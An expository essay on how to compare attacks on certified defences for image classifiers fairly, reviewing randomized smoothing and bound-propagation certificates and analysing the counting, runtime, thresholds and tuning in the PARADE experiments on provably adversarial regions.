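# Evaluating attacks on certified defences fairly: counts of verified regions, runtime, excluded images and claimed attack strength

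## What a certified defence promises and what an attack on it can achieve

An image classifier computes a score for each class from a picture's pixel values and outputs the class with the highest score. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported that a deliberately chosen change, too faint for a person to see, can make a neural network output almost any class. The paper called the altered inputs adversarial examples, a term still in use.

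Many defences followed, and researchers evaluated most of them by running the best attacks they knew against a trained network and reporting how often those attacks failed. Stronger attacks later broke many of these defences. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, call this a "cat-and-mouse game", and certified defences are an attempt to end it. A certified defence is a classifier that has a procedure for proving that its answer stays the same within a stated distance of an input. The proof is the certificate, and the distance is the certified radius, R.

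Distance here usually means one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm of a change is the largest amount by which any pixel value moves. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Most papers scale pixel values from 0 to 1, so an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 lets every value move by up to 8 of its 255 steps. Cohen and colleagues note that an ℓ2 distance of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 steps, 100 pixels by 25 each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 each.

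### Searching for adversarial examples

The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes as the standard benchmark for defences. It starts at or near the original image and computes the gradient of the network's loss, which gives, for each pixel, the direction that makes the correct answer look worse. It takes a small step that way. If the step has left the permitted ball around the original, it moves back to the nearest point inside, and then it repeats. In symbols, with step size α, correct class y and Π for the move back into the ball:

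x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + α · sign(∇L(x(t), y)) )

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but granted that isolated points with much higher loss might exist. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) show such a case in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. PGD with 200 iterations and 10 random restarts never changed the network's answer on an image of a handwritten eight, but an exhaustive search within the same perturbation limit found an altered eight that the network classified as a two.

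So when PGD fails, either there was nothing to find or PGD missed it, and the failure alone cannot tell the two apart.

### Proving a whole region with bounds

A verifier is a program that tries to prove a property of a network for every input in a region. The score margin is the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival class. If the smallest margin in the region is above zero for every rival, the network assigns every input in the region to the correct class.

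Finding that smallest margin exactly takes a lot of computation, and in the worst case the running time grows exponentially with the size of the network. To prove that the smallest margin is positive, it is enough to find a positive lower bound, which is a number guaranteed to be no larger than the smallest margin.

Interval bound propagation produces a certificate with the least computation. It gives each pixel a range of values and computes the resulting ranges layer by layer. At a layer with weights W and offsets b, the centres of the ranges become W times the old centres plus b, and the half-widths become |W| times the old half-widths. At a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, the method applies the function to both ends of the range. Gowal and colleagues estimate that this takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network.

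The drawback of interval arithmetic is that its bounds can be loose. Suppose a network has a single input x between 0 and 1, two hidden units that both copy x, and a margin equal to the first unit minus the second plus 0.5. The margin is 0.5 for every x. Interval arithmetic uses only the fact that each unit lies between 0 and 1, so it must allow for the first being 0 while the second is 1. Its lower bound is therefore −0.5, and the verifier cannot show that the answer is constant. Tighter methods track linear functions of the input instead of ranges, so the two copies of x cancel in this example and the bound is 0.5.

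A verifier that may fail to prove a true statement in this way is incomplete. A complete verifier settles every case given enough time, usually by branch and bound, which splits the problem where the bound is too loose and bounds each part. For example, if the range of x above is split into three equal pieces, interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of about 0.17 on each, which proves the statement. In practice, the splits are usually at the network's ReLU units, and there can be very many of them.

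That definition assumes the verifier has enough time. Under a time limit, even a complete verifier can leave cases unresolved, and the evaluator has to choose how to score them. Gowal and colleagues allowed ten minutes per example, tried a method that needed less computation on timeout, and counted any examples still unresolved as attackable.

There can be many open cases. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) trained networks for provability on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and allowed up to 600 seconds of verification per image. At an ℓ∞ limit of 2/255, the networks classified 70.6% of test images correctly under AutoAttack, a widely used battery of attacks, and the verifier certified 64.4%. Neither the attack nor the proof succeeded for roughly 6% of the images. A network trained only to resist attacks classified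 73.3% correctly under AutoAttack, but the verifier could certify just 1.2% of the first 500 images. Since that network gets about 27% of images wrong, with or without an attack, roughly 72% are neither successfully attacked nor certified.

### Randomised smoothing

The second family of certificates, smoothing, treats the network as a black box instead of analysing its internals, so it works with any architecture. It turns any ordinary network, the base network f, into a smoothed classifier g, which adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of an input and returns the class that f gives them most often. According to *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026), smoothing still scales to larger models and datasets than verification does.

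Suppose f gives the top class with probability pA under the noise and the runner-up with probability pB. Cohen and colleagues proved that g's answer is constant within the ℓ2 radius

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the two inverse values are 1.28 and −1.28, so R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

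In the two-class case, the formula comes from a worst-case argument. Of all base networks that return the top class with probability pA around x, the one most vulnerable to a shift has a flat decision boundary at right angles to the shift. For that network, a shift of length d lowers the top class's probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ). In the example, a shift of 0.3 lowers it from 0.90 to about 0.75, and a shift of 0.64 lowers it to one half. For any other such network, the probability stays at least as high. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger ball from the probabilities alone, though a particular network may well be robust beyond R.

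Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so the procedure CERTIFY estimates it:

1. Run f on a small number of noisy copies (100 in most of the paper's experiments) and take the most common class as the guess.
2. Run f on a large fresh batch (100,000) and count how often the guess appears.
3. From the count, compute a lower confidence bound on pA that holds with probability 1 − α. The default α is 0.001.
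4. If the bound exceeds one half, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(pA), which is the formula above with pB set to 1 − pA. Otherwise abstain, that is, give no answer.

The certificate is therefore probabilistic. Each time CERTIFY runs, there is at most a 0.1% chance that its sampling will produce a false radius.

The radius also depends on the number of noisy copies sampled. If 90% of 100,000 copies get the same label at σ = 0.5, the certified radius is about 0.63. With 1,000 copies, the same percentage gives a radius of about 0.56 for the same network and image. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the radius is only about 3.8σ. Sampling is also slow. Certifying one image from ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, took 110 seconds on the hardware used in the experiments.

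Plain prediction is much faster, taking 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but it also abstains when the vote is close. On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

### What is left for an attacker

If a certificate is sound, meaning that what it states is true, then by definition no attack, however clever, can change the classifier's answer inside the certified radius. Someone who finds a label change inside that radius has found either an error in the proof or the code, or a false certificate of the kind that smoothing allows with small probability.

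The smoothing guarantee covers the smoothed classifier g, so an attacker may still fool the base network f inside R. Just inside the radius, an attacker can also bring the vote so close to even that the sampled prediction mostly abstains, which the certificate permits. The evaluator decides whether an abstention counts as a successful attack.

"Attacking a certified defence" therefore means something other than breaking the certificate, and in the literature it means one of three things.

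One aim of an attack is to find an adversarial example outside the certified radius but close to the original image. The certified radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, and a successful attack gives an upper bound. Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Et Tu Certifications* that the gap between the two shows how tight the certificate might be. Their Certification Aware Attack uses the certificates to guide its search. A weak attack gives a loose upper bound. Cohen and colleagues had suggested maximising the base network's average loss over noisy copies of the image, but found the attack ineffective. In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) got much stronger attacks by averaging the network's class probabilities first and then taking the loss of that average, which targets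 g directly.

An attack can also aim for a spoofed certificate, which is a valid certificate issued for a wrong label on an input the attacker has altered. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) introduced the idea with the Shadow Attack, whose changes are smooth and balanced in colour but can be large in norm. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, the spoofed radii averaged 0.65, against 0.47 for unaltered images. On ImageNet at the same noise level, the spoofed radii were smaller, averaging 0.38 against 0.61, though the attack tried only ten target classes there to save computation. *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates* (Vo, Haq and colleagues, 2026) presents GhostCert, which spoofs certificates with changes that are harder to see.

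The title *Breaking certified defenses* slightly overstates the result, since Ghiasi and colleagues themselves say that the certificates remain technically correct. Spoofing a certificate also requires a minimum change to the image. Suppose the original image has certified radius R for the right class, and the altered image has certified radius R_adv for the wrong one. The certified balls around the two images cannot overlap, because g would have to assign two classes to any shared point. The altered image must therefore be at least R + R_adv from the original. If both radii are 0.64, the change is at least 1.28.

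The remaining aim is to find a whole region of adversarial inputs. The bounding methods do not require the region to surround a clean image or the class to be correct, so the same verifier can prove that the network misclassifies every point in some box. Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues (2020) used this in *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* to build PARADE, a method that outputs a provably adversarial region, which is a connected set of inputs that the network provably misclassifies throughout.

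### What certificates do not promise

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security, and most of their case concerns how papers describe certificates. A certificate bounds the distance to the nearest input with a different label, but papers often describe it as the distance to the nearest adversarial example. The two distances are the same only if the current label is right, which researchers know from their test sets but a deployed system does not. A certificate therefore cannot be used to tell a clean input from an altered one. They give the example of a classifier that returns the same class with probability 0.75 for every input. By the formula above, at σ = 0.5, it would certify every image at a radius of about 0.34, including those it mislabels.

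Each certificate is also specific to a norm. On a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 pixel values, an ℓ2 radius of 0.64 guarantees the prediction against ℓ∞ changes only up to 0.64/√3072, or about 3/255. A small rotation can fall outside the certified radius. The position paper also argues that publishing certificates helps attackers, because they then know where not to look, and warns of "security theater" if users take the word "guarantee" at face value.

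The paper also accepts the reply that a partial guarantee is better than none, but this reply seems stronger than the paper allows. If a defender knows that attackers can move an input by at most some distance, and the input that arrives has a certified radius larger than that, then the original had the same label and the attack achieved nothing. That label may still be wrong, but the attacker did not cause the error. This argument depends on attackers being limited to a known distance, and Shadow Attack succeeds because it ignores any such limit.

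Anyone comparing attacks on these defences has to make four choices. The first is what to count: images, pairs of an image and a target class, or regions. The second is the budget, since more time settles more verification cases and more samples enlarge a smoothed radius. The third is which inputs to include. Ghiasi and colleagues, for instance, reported success rates only for images on which the smoothed classifier did not abstain. The fourth is how to measure strength. An attack that seeks the closest adversarial example is stronger when the distance is shorter, while one that seeks a spoofed certificate is stronger when R_adv is larger. Because of the geometry above, a larger R_adv requires a greater distance, so a method can easily rank first on one measure and last on the other.

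## How provably adversarial regions are built and counted

PARADE takes an image that a network classifies correctly and one wrong class as the target. It returns a box, which sets a lower and an upper limit for every pixel value, and a proof that the network outputs the target class for every image within those limits. For changes to pixel values, Dimitrov and colleagues use DeepPoly, a verifier that tracks linear functions of the input.

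### From attacks to a proved box

The method has five steps:

1. Run PGD repeatedly within an ℓ∞ limit ε of the image, aiming for the target class, and keep the adversarial examples it finds.
2. Fit a box O around them. For each pixel, the limits are the smallest and largest values in any of the examples.
3. Ask the verifier for a linear function L that nowhere in the box exceeds the target class's score margin. If the smallest value of L in the box is at least zero, the proof is complete, so return the box.
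4. Otherwise the smallest value is some negative number −e. Tighten the limits until the smallest value of L is at least −c·e, where c lies between 0 and 1, and give up as little of the box as possible.
5. Go back to step 3 with the smaller box. Report failure after a set number of rounds.

The box O is only a guess at the true adversarial region. Dimitrov (2022), in *Generating provably robust adversarial examples*, notes that it may contain images that are not adversarial and may leave out part of the region. Shrinking the box can remove the non-adversarial images, but it cannot recover parts of the region that the attacks missed.

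To illustrate step 4, suppose an image has two pixels, a and b, which can each take the eleven values from 0 to 10, and the verifier returns L = 3a + b − 12. The smallest value of L is −12, at a = b = 0. With c = 0, the new box has to raise this minimum to 0. Raising the lower limit of a to 4 does this while removing the fewest images, and keeps 7 × 11 = 77 of the 121. With c = 0.5, the minimum only has to reach −6, so the lower limit of a rises only to 2 and 99 images remain. The verifier has not yet proved this larger box, but its bounds usually tighten as the box shrinks, so the next round may prove it without shrinking it further. A value of c close to 1 therefore tends to give larger regions but need more rounds. Dimitrov and colleagues tuned c for each experiment to balance size against runtime.

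Their baseline, uniform shrinking, ignores the weights in L and tightens all the pixel ranges equally until the verifier succeeds. In the example, this moves every side of the box in by 3, which leaves 5 × 5 = 25 images instead of 77. The loss compounds with the number of pixels. Images in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so halving the number of values each pixel can take divides the size of a region by 2^784, or about 10^236.

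On its own, PARADE failed to converge on two of the three MNIST networks, where the verifier's shortfall on O was above 1,000. For these networks, Dimitrov and colleagues first applied uniform shrinking, the baseline method, until the shortfall was below 100, and then ran PARADE. The two networks supply 82 of the 194 cases in the comparison, so in 42% of the cases the PARADE result comes from running the baseline and then PARADE.

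### From 500 classifications to 194 pairs

The pixel-intensity experiment covers five networks, each tested on the first 100 test images of its dataset. Only the larger CIFAR-10 network had adversarial training. The table gives results for uniform shrinking (U) and the box version of PARADE (P).

| Network | ε | Correct images | Attackable images | Attackable pairs | Verified regions, U / P | Average time in seconds, U / P | Median size, U / P |
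|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 8×200 | 0.045 | 97 | 22 | 53 | 41 / 53 | 272 / 114 | 10^24 / 10^121 |
| MNIST ConvSmall | 0.12 | 100 | 21 | 32 | 31 / 32 | 171 / 74 | 10^339 / 10^494 |
| MNIST ConvBig | 0.05 | 98 | 18 | 29 | 15 / 28 | 1,933 / 880 | 10^9 / 10^137 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall | 0.006 | 59 | 23 | 44 | 28 / 44 | 238 / 113 | 10^360 / 10^486 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvBig | 0.008 | 60 | 25 | 36 | 26 / 36 | 479 / 404 | 10^380 / 10^573 |
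| Total | | 414 | 109 | 194 | 141 / 193 | | |

An attackable pair is an image and a wrong class for which the ordinary attack succeeds. A pair counts as a verified region for a method if the method proves that a region containing more than 1,000 distinct images is adversarial. PARADE succeeds on 99.5% of attackable pairs and uniform shrinking on 73%.

Both percentages depend on what the experiment excluded. The networks misclassified 86 of the 500 inputs, and the attack found no adversarial example for another 305. Each of the 414 correctly classified inputs has nine possible wrong classes, giving 3,726 pairs, of which only about 5% were attackable. The 99.5% success rate therefore measures how often PARADE turns a successful attack into a proved region, not how often it defeats networks.

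The number of attackable pairs also depends on ε, which Dimitrov and colleagues chose so that the attack would sometimes succeed and sometimes fail. This choice is sensible, since too small an ε would leave no pairs, but it means the networks can't be ranked by robustness from their numbers of attackable images. For example, MNIST ConvSmall has 21 attackable images at ε = 0.12, and CIFAR-10 ConvBig has 25 at an ε fifteen times smaller.

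The number of attackable pairs also depends on the attack. *Scalable Inference of Symbolic Adversarial Examples* (Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the work, used two attack algorithms and a different shrinking method. Like the later version, it used the first 100 test images and MNIST networks with the same names and values of ε. It found 64 attackable pairs on ConvSmall and 12 on ConvBig, compared with 32 and 29 in the later version. If the trained networks were the same, changing the attack halved one denominator and more than doubled the other. Comparing two methods on the same list of pairs is still fair, but comparing success rates from different papers is much riskier, even when the network, images and ε all appear to match.

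### Pairs, images and independence

The 194 pairs come from 109 attackable images, nearly two per image on average. Pairs from one image share a starting point, and if the verifier's bounds are loose around that image for one target class, they may well be loose for another. A confidence interval that treated the 194 results as independent would probably be too narrow.

Even the count of 109 attackable images overstates the variety of the data, because the three MNIST networks were all tested on the same 100 digits and the two CIFAR-10 networks on the same 100 photographs. The 109 could include as few as 47 different pictures.

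Counting images instead of pairs could change the comparison a great deal. Suppose a method succeeds on an image if it verifies a region for at least one target class. PARADE would then succeed on 108 or 109 of the 109 images, because it fails on a single pair. Based on the published totals, uniform shrinking could succeed on as few as 56 images if its failures fall mostly on images with only one attackable class, or as many as 106 if they fall mostly on images where another class worked. Uniform shrinking also failed on the pair that PARADE missed, so PARADE's lead could be anything from 2 to 52 images. Calculating the exact lead would require the results for individual pairs.

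Counts of images and counts of pairs are easy to confuse. Dimitrov writes that PARADE succeeded for all but one attackable image, but the accompanying figure, 28 out of 29, is a count of pairs. The image in the failed pair may have had a verified region for another class.

Counting images is the better way to find out whether an attacker can cause any error on an image. Pairs make more sense if the attacker needs a particular wrong answer, or if the aim is to test the shrinking procedure on as many starting boxes as possible. This experiment is closer to the last case.

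### The 1,000-image threshold

The term "verified region" would mean very little without a minimum size, because a single adversarial image is a region of size one and the verifier's bounds are exact at a single point. If the centre of O is adversarial, uniform shrinking will always reach a provable region, though it may be too small to be of interest. Some or even most of the baseline's 53 failures could be regions that were proved but contained too few images. Dimitrov and colleagues do not report how many were.

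The threshold is still very low compared with the sizes these regions can reach. If ten of the 784 pixels in a digit image can each take two neighbouring values and the rest are fixed, the region holds 2^10 = 1,024 images and is counted. With nine such pixels, it holds 512 and is not counted. Each counted region adds one to the total, whether it holds 1,024 images or 10^573.

The 2020 version set the minimum region size at 10,000 images, the number of attacks used to build the starting box, so a region had to contain at least as many images as the attacks had already supplied. Raising the threshold in the 2022 experiment would probably reduce the baseline's count more than PARADE's, since the baseline's median regions are smaller on every network. Lowering it towards one would help the baseline and could erase most of PARADE's lead in the count.

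PARADE's only failure, on MNIST ConvBig, is also due to the threshold. The starting box O for that pair held fewer than 1,000 images, and every method in the table works inside O, so none could have succeeded on it. The highest possible score was therefore 193, which PARADE reached.

This is why uniform shrinking also failed on that pair, so PARADE succeeded on every pair where uniform shrinking did. PARADE also verified the other 52 pairs where uniform shrinking failed. This makes the comparison of counts more reliable than it would be from the two totals alone. However, PARADE has already reached the highest possible count, so the count can't distinguish it from a stronger method.

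### What a size of 10^573 means

Dimitrov and colleagues find the size of a box by counting how many of the 256 possible levels each pixel value can take within its limits, then multiplying the counts. Three pixel values with 2, 3 and 4 levels give 24 images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the products become enormous.

Region sizes are easier to grasp when expressed per pixel value. A box of size 10^573 would allow each of the 3,072 values about 1.54 levels, while the baseline's 10^380 on the same network corresponds to about 1.33 levels. PARADE's median region is therefore 10^193 times as large as the baseline's and about 16% wider per pixel value. The per-value figure gives a better idea of how much freedom the region allows.

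The size of a box also limits how many values can vary. Each value that varies has at least two levels, so a box of 10^573 images can have at most about 1,900 of them, and more than 1,100 values must stay fixed. Brightening the whole picture by one level would change those fixed values and take the image out of the box. The result might still be adversarial, but the certificate would not cover it, even though Dimitrov and colleagues describe these regions as robust to changes in pixel intensity.

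Dimitrov and colleagues report median region sizes. A mean would be close to useless, because the largest region would dominate it. For example, three of the regions they illustrate for MNIST ConvSmall contain 10^520, 10^652 and 10^708 images. The median is 10^652, but the mean is about 3 × 10^707, which is just the largest size divided by three. Medians do hide the spread, and the paper's illustrations do little to show it, since all twelve regions pictured, across four networks, are larger than the median for their network.

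It is also unclear whether the paper's median "of all regions" includes failures or covers only verified regions. On MNIST ConvBig, the baseline verified 15 of 29 pairs. If the median includes failures, the reported 10^9 is the smallest of the 15 successes, and one fewer success would have lowered the median to 1,000 or below. If it covers only successes, the baseline's median is based on 15 pairs and PARADE's on 28.

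### How much of the adversarial region the box covers

A raw count is hard to interpret on its own. In the ℓ∞ ball around a CIFAR-10 image at ε = 0.008, each value can take up to five levels, so the ball can contain as many as 10^2147 images. A count of 10^573 is enormous but covers only a tiny fraction of a ball that size. A more useful measure would be the share of the adversarial region that the method has found.

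*Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023) defines the coverage ratio as the volume of the proved region divided by the volume of the exact set of inputs that give the chosen output. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also aims for volume. Its method splits the input region into pieces, proves a polytope (a shape with flat faces) in each, and takes the union. Each new piece adds to the score in proportion to its volume, so the score needs no threshold like PARADE's.

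The denominator is hard to compute. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) proves that counting the inputs on which a network violates a property is #P-complete, which makes it one of the hardest problems in the counting class #P. Sampling can estimate the volume of a region that fills a fair share of the space, but in high dimensions the region is often too small. In 784 dimensions, for example, a cube with sides 90% as long as those of the surrounding cube fills only about 10^-36 of its volume.

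Sampling within the starting box is easier, but it can make the method seem closer to a proof than it is. On one digit and a small network, Dimitrov and colleagues drew 100,000 random images from the starting box, and every one was adversarial. A search aimed at the weak spots found 4,601 images that were not adversarial. In another test on a network of the same design, the starting box held 10^334 images, while the largest box they could fit inside the final proven region held 10^88. The ordinary attack may have found nearly all of the adversarial region while the proof covers almost none of it, and the result would still count as a verified region.

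### A stronger baseline

Uniform shrinking is a rather weak baseline. Liu, Tomioka and Cevher (2019), in *On Certifying Non-uniform Bounds against Adversarial Attacks*, had already shown that boxes with a separate width for each pixel can be larger than boxes with one common width. They studied regions around clean images in which the network's answer stays correct. Their method uses gradients to adjust each width, maximising the product of the widths subject to the verifier's bounds.

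Dimitrov and colleagues adapted this method to adversarial regions, gave it the same starting boxes as PARADE, and tested both on a new fully connected MNIST network. PARADE verified all 84 pairs and the adapted method verified 76, with similar runtimes of about 200 seconds. The median region size was 10^184 for PARADE and 10^46 for the adapted method.

This comparison is more informative about PARADE than the one with uniform shrinking, because the rival method also treats pixels separately. The rival verifies 90% of the pairs, so the difference in count is modest, but the difference in size remains large, at about 1.7 levels per pixel against 1.1. This may be partly because Liu and colleagues' boxes, in their original form, extend equally far on both sides of a central point, while PARADE can trim one side of a pixel's range and leave the other alone. The evidence is limited to one small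 network because the code Liu and colleagues released handles only fully connected networks.

### Runtime and the polyhedral version

In the main table, PARADE's box version is also faster than uniform shrinking on all five networks, by a factor of 1.2 to 2.4. The times are averages over the attackable pairs. Multiplied by the number of pairs, they total about 15 hours for PARADE and 29 for uniform shrinking. On every network, the box version verifies more regions, has a larger median region and takes less time, so there is no trade-off between regions and runtime to weigh.

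PARADE can optionally go on to look for a polyhedron, a region with slanted faces, that contains the proved box and still lies inside O. The polyhedron usually contains more images than the box, but they can't be counted by multiplying the number of levels available to each pixel, because the levels available to one pixel now depend on the values of the others. Dimitrov calls exact counting computationally hard and gives bounds instead. The lower bound is the number of images in the proved box, and the upper bound is the number in a box drawn around the polyhedron.

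For MNIST 8×200, the lower bound is 10^121 and the upper bound is 10^191. The upper bound can be far too high, because a shape may touch every side of a box and still fill very little of it. A triangle that cuts a square along its diagonal fills half of it, but the equivalent shape in ten dimensions fills less than one part in three million. The polyhedron could therefore be anywhere from barely larger than the box that gives the lower bound to 10^70 times its size.

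The polyhedral version verifies the same 193 pairs as the box version and takes about 79 hours in total. It is slower than uniform shrinking on four of the five networks, and on MNIST 8×200 it takes 1,556 seconds per pair, compared with 272 for uniform shrinking. With this version, the evaluator has to weigh time against the number and size of the regions. The gain in size over PARADE's box is known only to within those bounds.

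## Matching runtime between region-finding methods

The number of regions a method verifies depends on how long it runs. A verifier's bounds tighten when it splits a box into smaller pieces, so a method that verifies none of a box in a minute may verify most of it in an hour. If two methods run for different lengths of time, that alone could explain the difference between their counts. Dimitrov's summary of the PARADE results gives PARADE's counts and times but not the baseline's, so readers cannot judge whether 42 regions out of 46, at 441 seconds each, is good.

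In the pixel-intensity experiment, PARADE's box version was both faster and more successful, so extra runtime could not explain its advantage. In a second experiment, on geometric changes, Dimitrov and colleagues had to match the runtimes.

### Matching time by splitting

Each geometric change in the experiment has three or four parameters, such as an angle of rotation, a scaling factor and a shear. The region is a box of these parameters instead of pixel values. A verifier called DeepG computes linear bounds on all the images that the parameters in a box can produce, and PARADE uses those bounds to prove that the network misclassifies every one. The bounds are loose when the box is large, but with so few parameters it is practical to split the box and verify the pieces separately.

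PARADE cuts the starting box into two pieces, shrinks each one until the proof succeeds, and adds up the sizes. The baseline cuts the same box into many more pieces and tries the proof on each without shrinking it. More pieces take more time, so Dimitrov and colleagues chose enough pieces for the baseline to take about as long as PARADE, or longer.

The table gives the baseline (B) first and PARADE (P) second. "Brightness" includes contrast, and the times are averages over all attackable pairs.

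| Network | Changes | Pairs | Pieces, B / P | Average time in seconds, B / P | Verified regions, B / P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST ConvSmall | Rotation, scaling, shear | 54 | 20 / 2 | 890 / 774 | 10 / 51 |
| MNIST ConvSmall | Scaling, translation | 56 | 36 / 2 | 682 / 521 | 5 / 51 |
| MNIST ConvSmall | Scaling, rotation, brightness | 48 | 24 / 2 | 420 / 370 | 2 / 40 |
| MNIST ConvBig | Rotation, scaling, shear | 50 | 16 / 2 | 812 / 835 | 9 / 44 |
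| MNIST ConvBig | Scaling, translation | 46 | 16 / 2 | 435 / 441 | 2 / 42 |
| MNIST ConvBig | Scaling, rotation, brightness | 52 | 24 / 2 | 801 / 537 | 2 / 46 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall | Rotation, scaling, shear | 29 | 20 / 2 | 1,829 / 1,369 | 1 / 29 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall | Scaling, translation | 32 | 36 / 2 | 1,489 / 954 | 1 / 32 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall | Scaling, rotation, brightness | 25 | 40 / 2 | 2,189 / 1,481 | 1 / 21 |
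| Total | | 392 | | | 33 / 356 |

The baseline verified 8% of the pairs and PARADE 91%. Multiplying each average time by its number of pairs gives about 101 hours for the baseline and 79 for PARADE, so the baseline ran about 27% longer in total. The baseline therefore took about three hours per verified region, and PARADE about 13 minutes. In every case where the baseline succeeded, PARADE's region was larger.

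In two rows the baseline took slightly less time than PARADE (812 seconds against 835, and 435 against 441). An exact match was hardly possible because the number of pieces can only change in jumps. In both rows the baseline used 16 pieces, with four slices of one parameter and two of each of the others. A fifth slice of the first parameter would have made 20 pieces, 25% more.

Gaps of 1% and 3% are also small enough to come from trivial details of a set-up. *Pitfalls and Best Practices in Algorithm Configuration* (2017) describes runtime differences of up to 20% that arose because one tool passed a program the absolute path to its input file and another passed a relative path. The length of the path changed the layout of the program's data in memory.

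The baseline would probably have failed even with somewhat more time. Halving every piece along each of three parameters turns 16 pieces into 128. If each piece took as long as before, verification would take eight times as long, or 16 times as long with four parameters.

A better baseline might have verified many more regions in the same time. In the pixel-intensity experiment, uniform shrinking verified 73% of the pairs, far more than the splitting baseline does here. An obvious baseline for the geometric experiment would cut the box into two pieces, as PARADE does, and then shrink each piece uniformly. Its losses would compound over only three or four parameters instead of hundreds of pixels, and it would probably verify many more than 33 regions. The table is therefore good evidence that shrinking beats splitting alone, but much weaker evidence that PARADE's way of shrinking is the best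 one.

### How the setting c changes the result

PARADE's runtime depends on c, the setting that controls how much of the box it removes in each round. Dimitrov and colleagues tried five values of c on MNIST ConvBig with scaling and translation, which has 46 attackable pairs. The seconds per verified region are the average time multiplied by 46 and divided by the number verified, so that time spent on failures counts too.

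| Method | Verified regions | Average time in seconds | Average rounds | Seconds per verified region | Median size, lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARADE, c = 0.45 | 25 | 264 | 1.6 | 486 | 10^59 |
| PARADE, c = 0.55 | 36 | 333 | 2.9 | 426 | 10^52 |
| PARADE, c = 0.65 | 42 | 441 | 4.5 | 483 | 10^64 |
| PARADE, c = 0.75 | 44 | 585 | 6.7 | 612 | 10^67 |
| PARADE, c = 0.85 | 44 | 871 | 10.6 | 911 | 10^113 |
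| Splitting baseline | 2 | 435 | – | about 10,000 | not reported |

PARADE beats the baseline at every value of c. Even at c = 0.45, it verifies 25 regions in 39% less time than the baseline takes to verify two. No reasonable way of combining these counts and times would put the baseline ahead.

The best value of c depends on the measure. Runs are shortest at 0.45, and the time per verified region is lowest at 0.55. Values of 0.75 and 0.85 tie for the most regions, but 0.85 takes much longer and gives the largest regions. Dimitrov and colleagues chose 0.65 as a good trade-off between speed and the number of regions, though it is not the best on any of these measures.

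The computation time per extra region rises steeply. Going from 0.45 to 0.55 adds 11 regions at about five minutes each, and going from 0.65 to 0.75 adds two at about 55 minutes each. The last step, to 0.85, takes another 3.7 hours over the 46 pairs and adds no regions, but it raises the lower bound on the median size from 10^67 to 10^113, an improvement that the region count doesn't reflect.

Runtime grows almost linearly with the number of rounds, at about 140 seconds per pair plus 68 seconds per round. The fixed part presumably includes work such as finding the attacks. It explains why the fastest setting, c = 0.45, doesn't take the least time per region. PARADE still spends the fixed 140 seconds on each of the 46 pairs but finds only 25 regions.

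The median size doesn't rise steadily either. It drops between 0.45 and 0.55, perhaps because the 11 additional regions are small.

### Tuning on the reported pairs

The sweep uses the same 46 pairs that supply one row of the main results. Choosing a setting on the same data used to report results tends to overstate the method's performance, since the chosen value may suit those cases. *Pitfalls and Best Practices in Algorithm Configuration* calls this over-tuning and recommends a separate set of test problems. In one experiment, an automatic tuner adjusted a randomised solver using a single random seed. The resulting settings looked excellent on that seed, but the gain did not carry over to 1,000 other seeds.

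Over-tuning can't explain PARADE's lead in the geometric experiment, because even the worst of the five settings verifies more than 12 times as many regions as the baseline. Dimitrov and colleagues also used c = 0.65 in eight of the nine rows and 0.75 in the other, CIFAR-10 with four parameters, which leaves little room for fitting c to each row. In the pixel-intensity experiment, c started at 0.99 and fell by 1% per round, so a value that works well in one experiment may work poorly in another.

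The baseline also requires a choice of how to split the ranges. Sixteen pieces could come from dividing the scaling range into four and each translation range into two, or from dividing the scaling range alone into 16. The two splits take similar time but might verify different numbers of regions. A fair comparison would put as much effort into choosing the split as into choosing c, although here a better split would have to close a gap of 40 regions out of 46.

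### A closer rival at about 200 seconds

Tuning matters more when the methods perform similarly. The closest method to PARADE is the one Liu and colleagues adapted, which verified 76 of the 84 pairs that PARADE verified. Both took about 200 seconds per pair, so each verified region took about 200 seconds with PARADE and 221 with the adapted method. These runtimes are nearly equal, and PARADE's real advantage is the size of its regions.

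The comparison covered only the shrinking phase, from shared starting boxes, so differences in the initial attacks could not affect the result. But it tested only one runtime, 200 seconds. The original method of Liu and colleagues adjusts the width of each pixel's range over a chosen number of iterations, then shrinks all the widths by 1% at a time until the proof holds. More iterations might give larger regions, and fewer might give almost the same regions sooner. Results at 50, 200 and 800 seconds would show whether the gap between the methods grows or closes.

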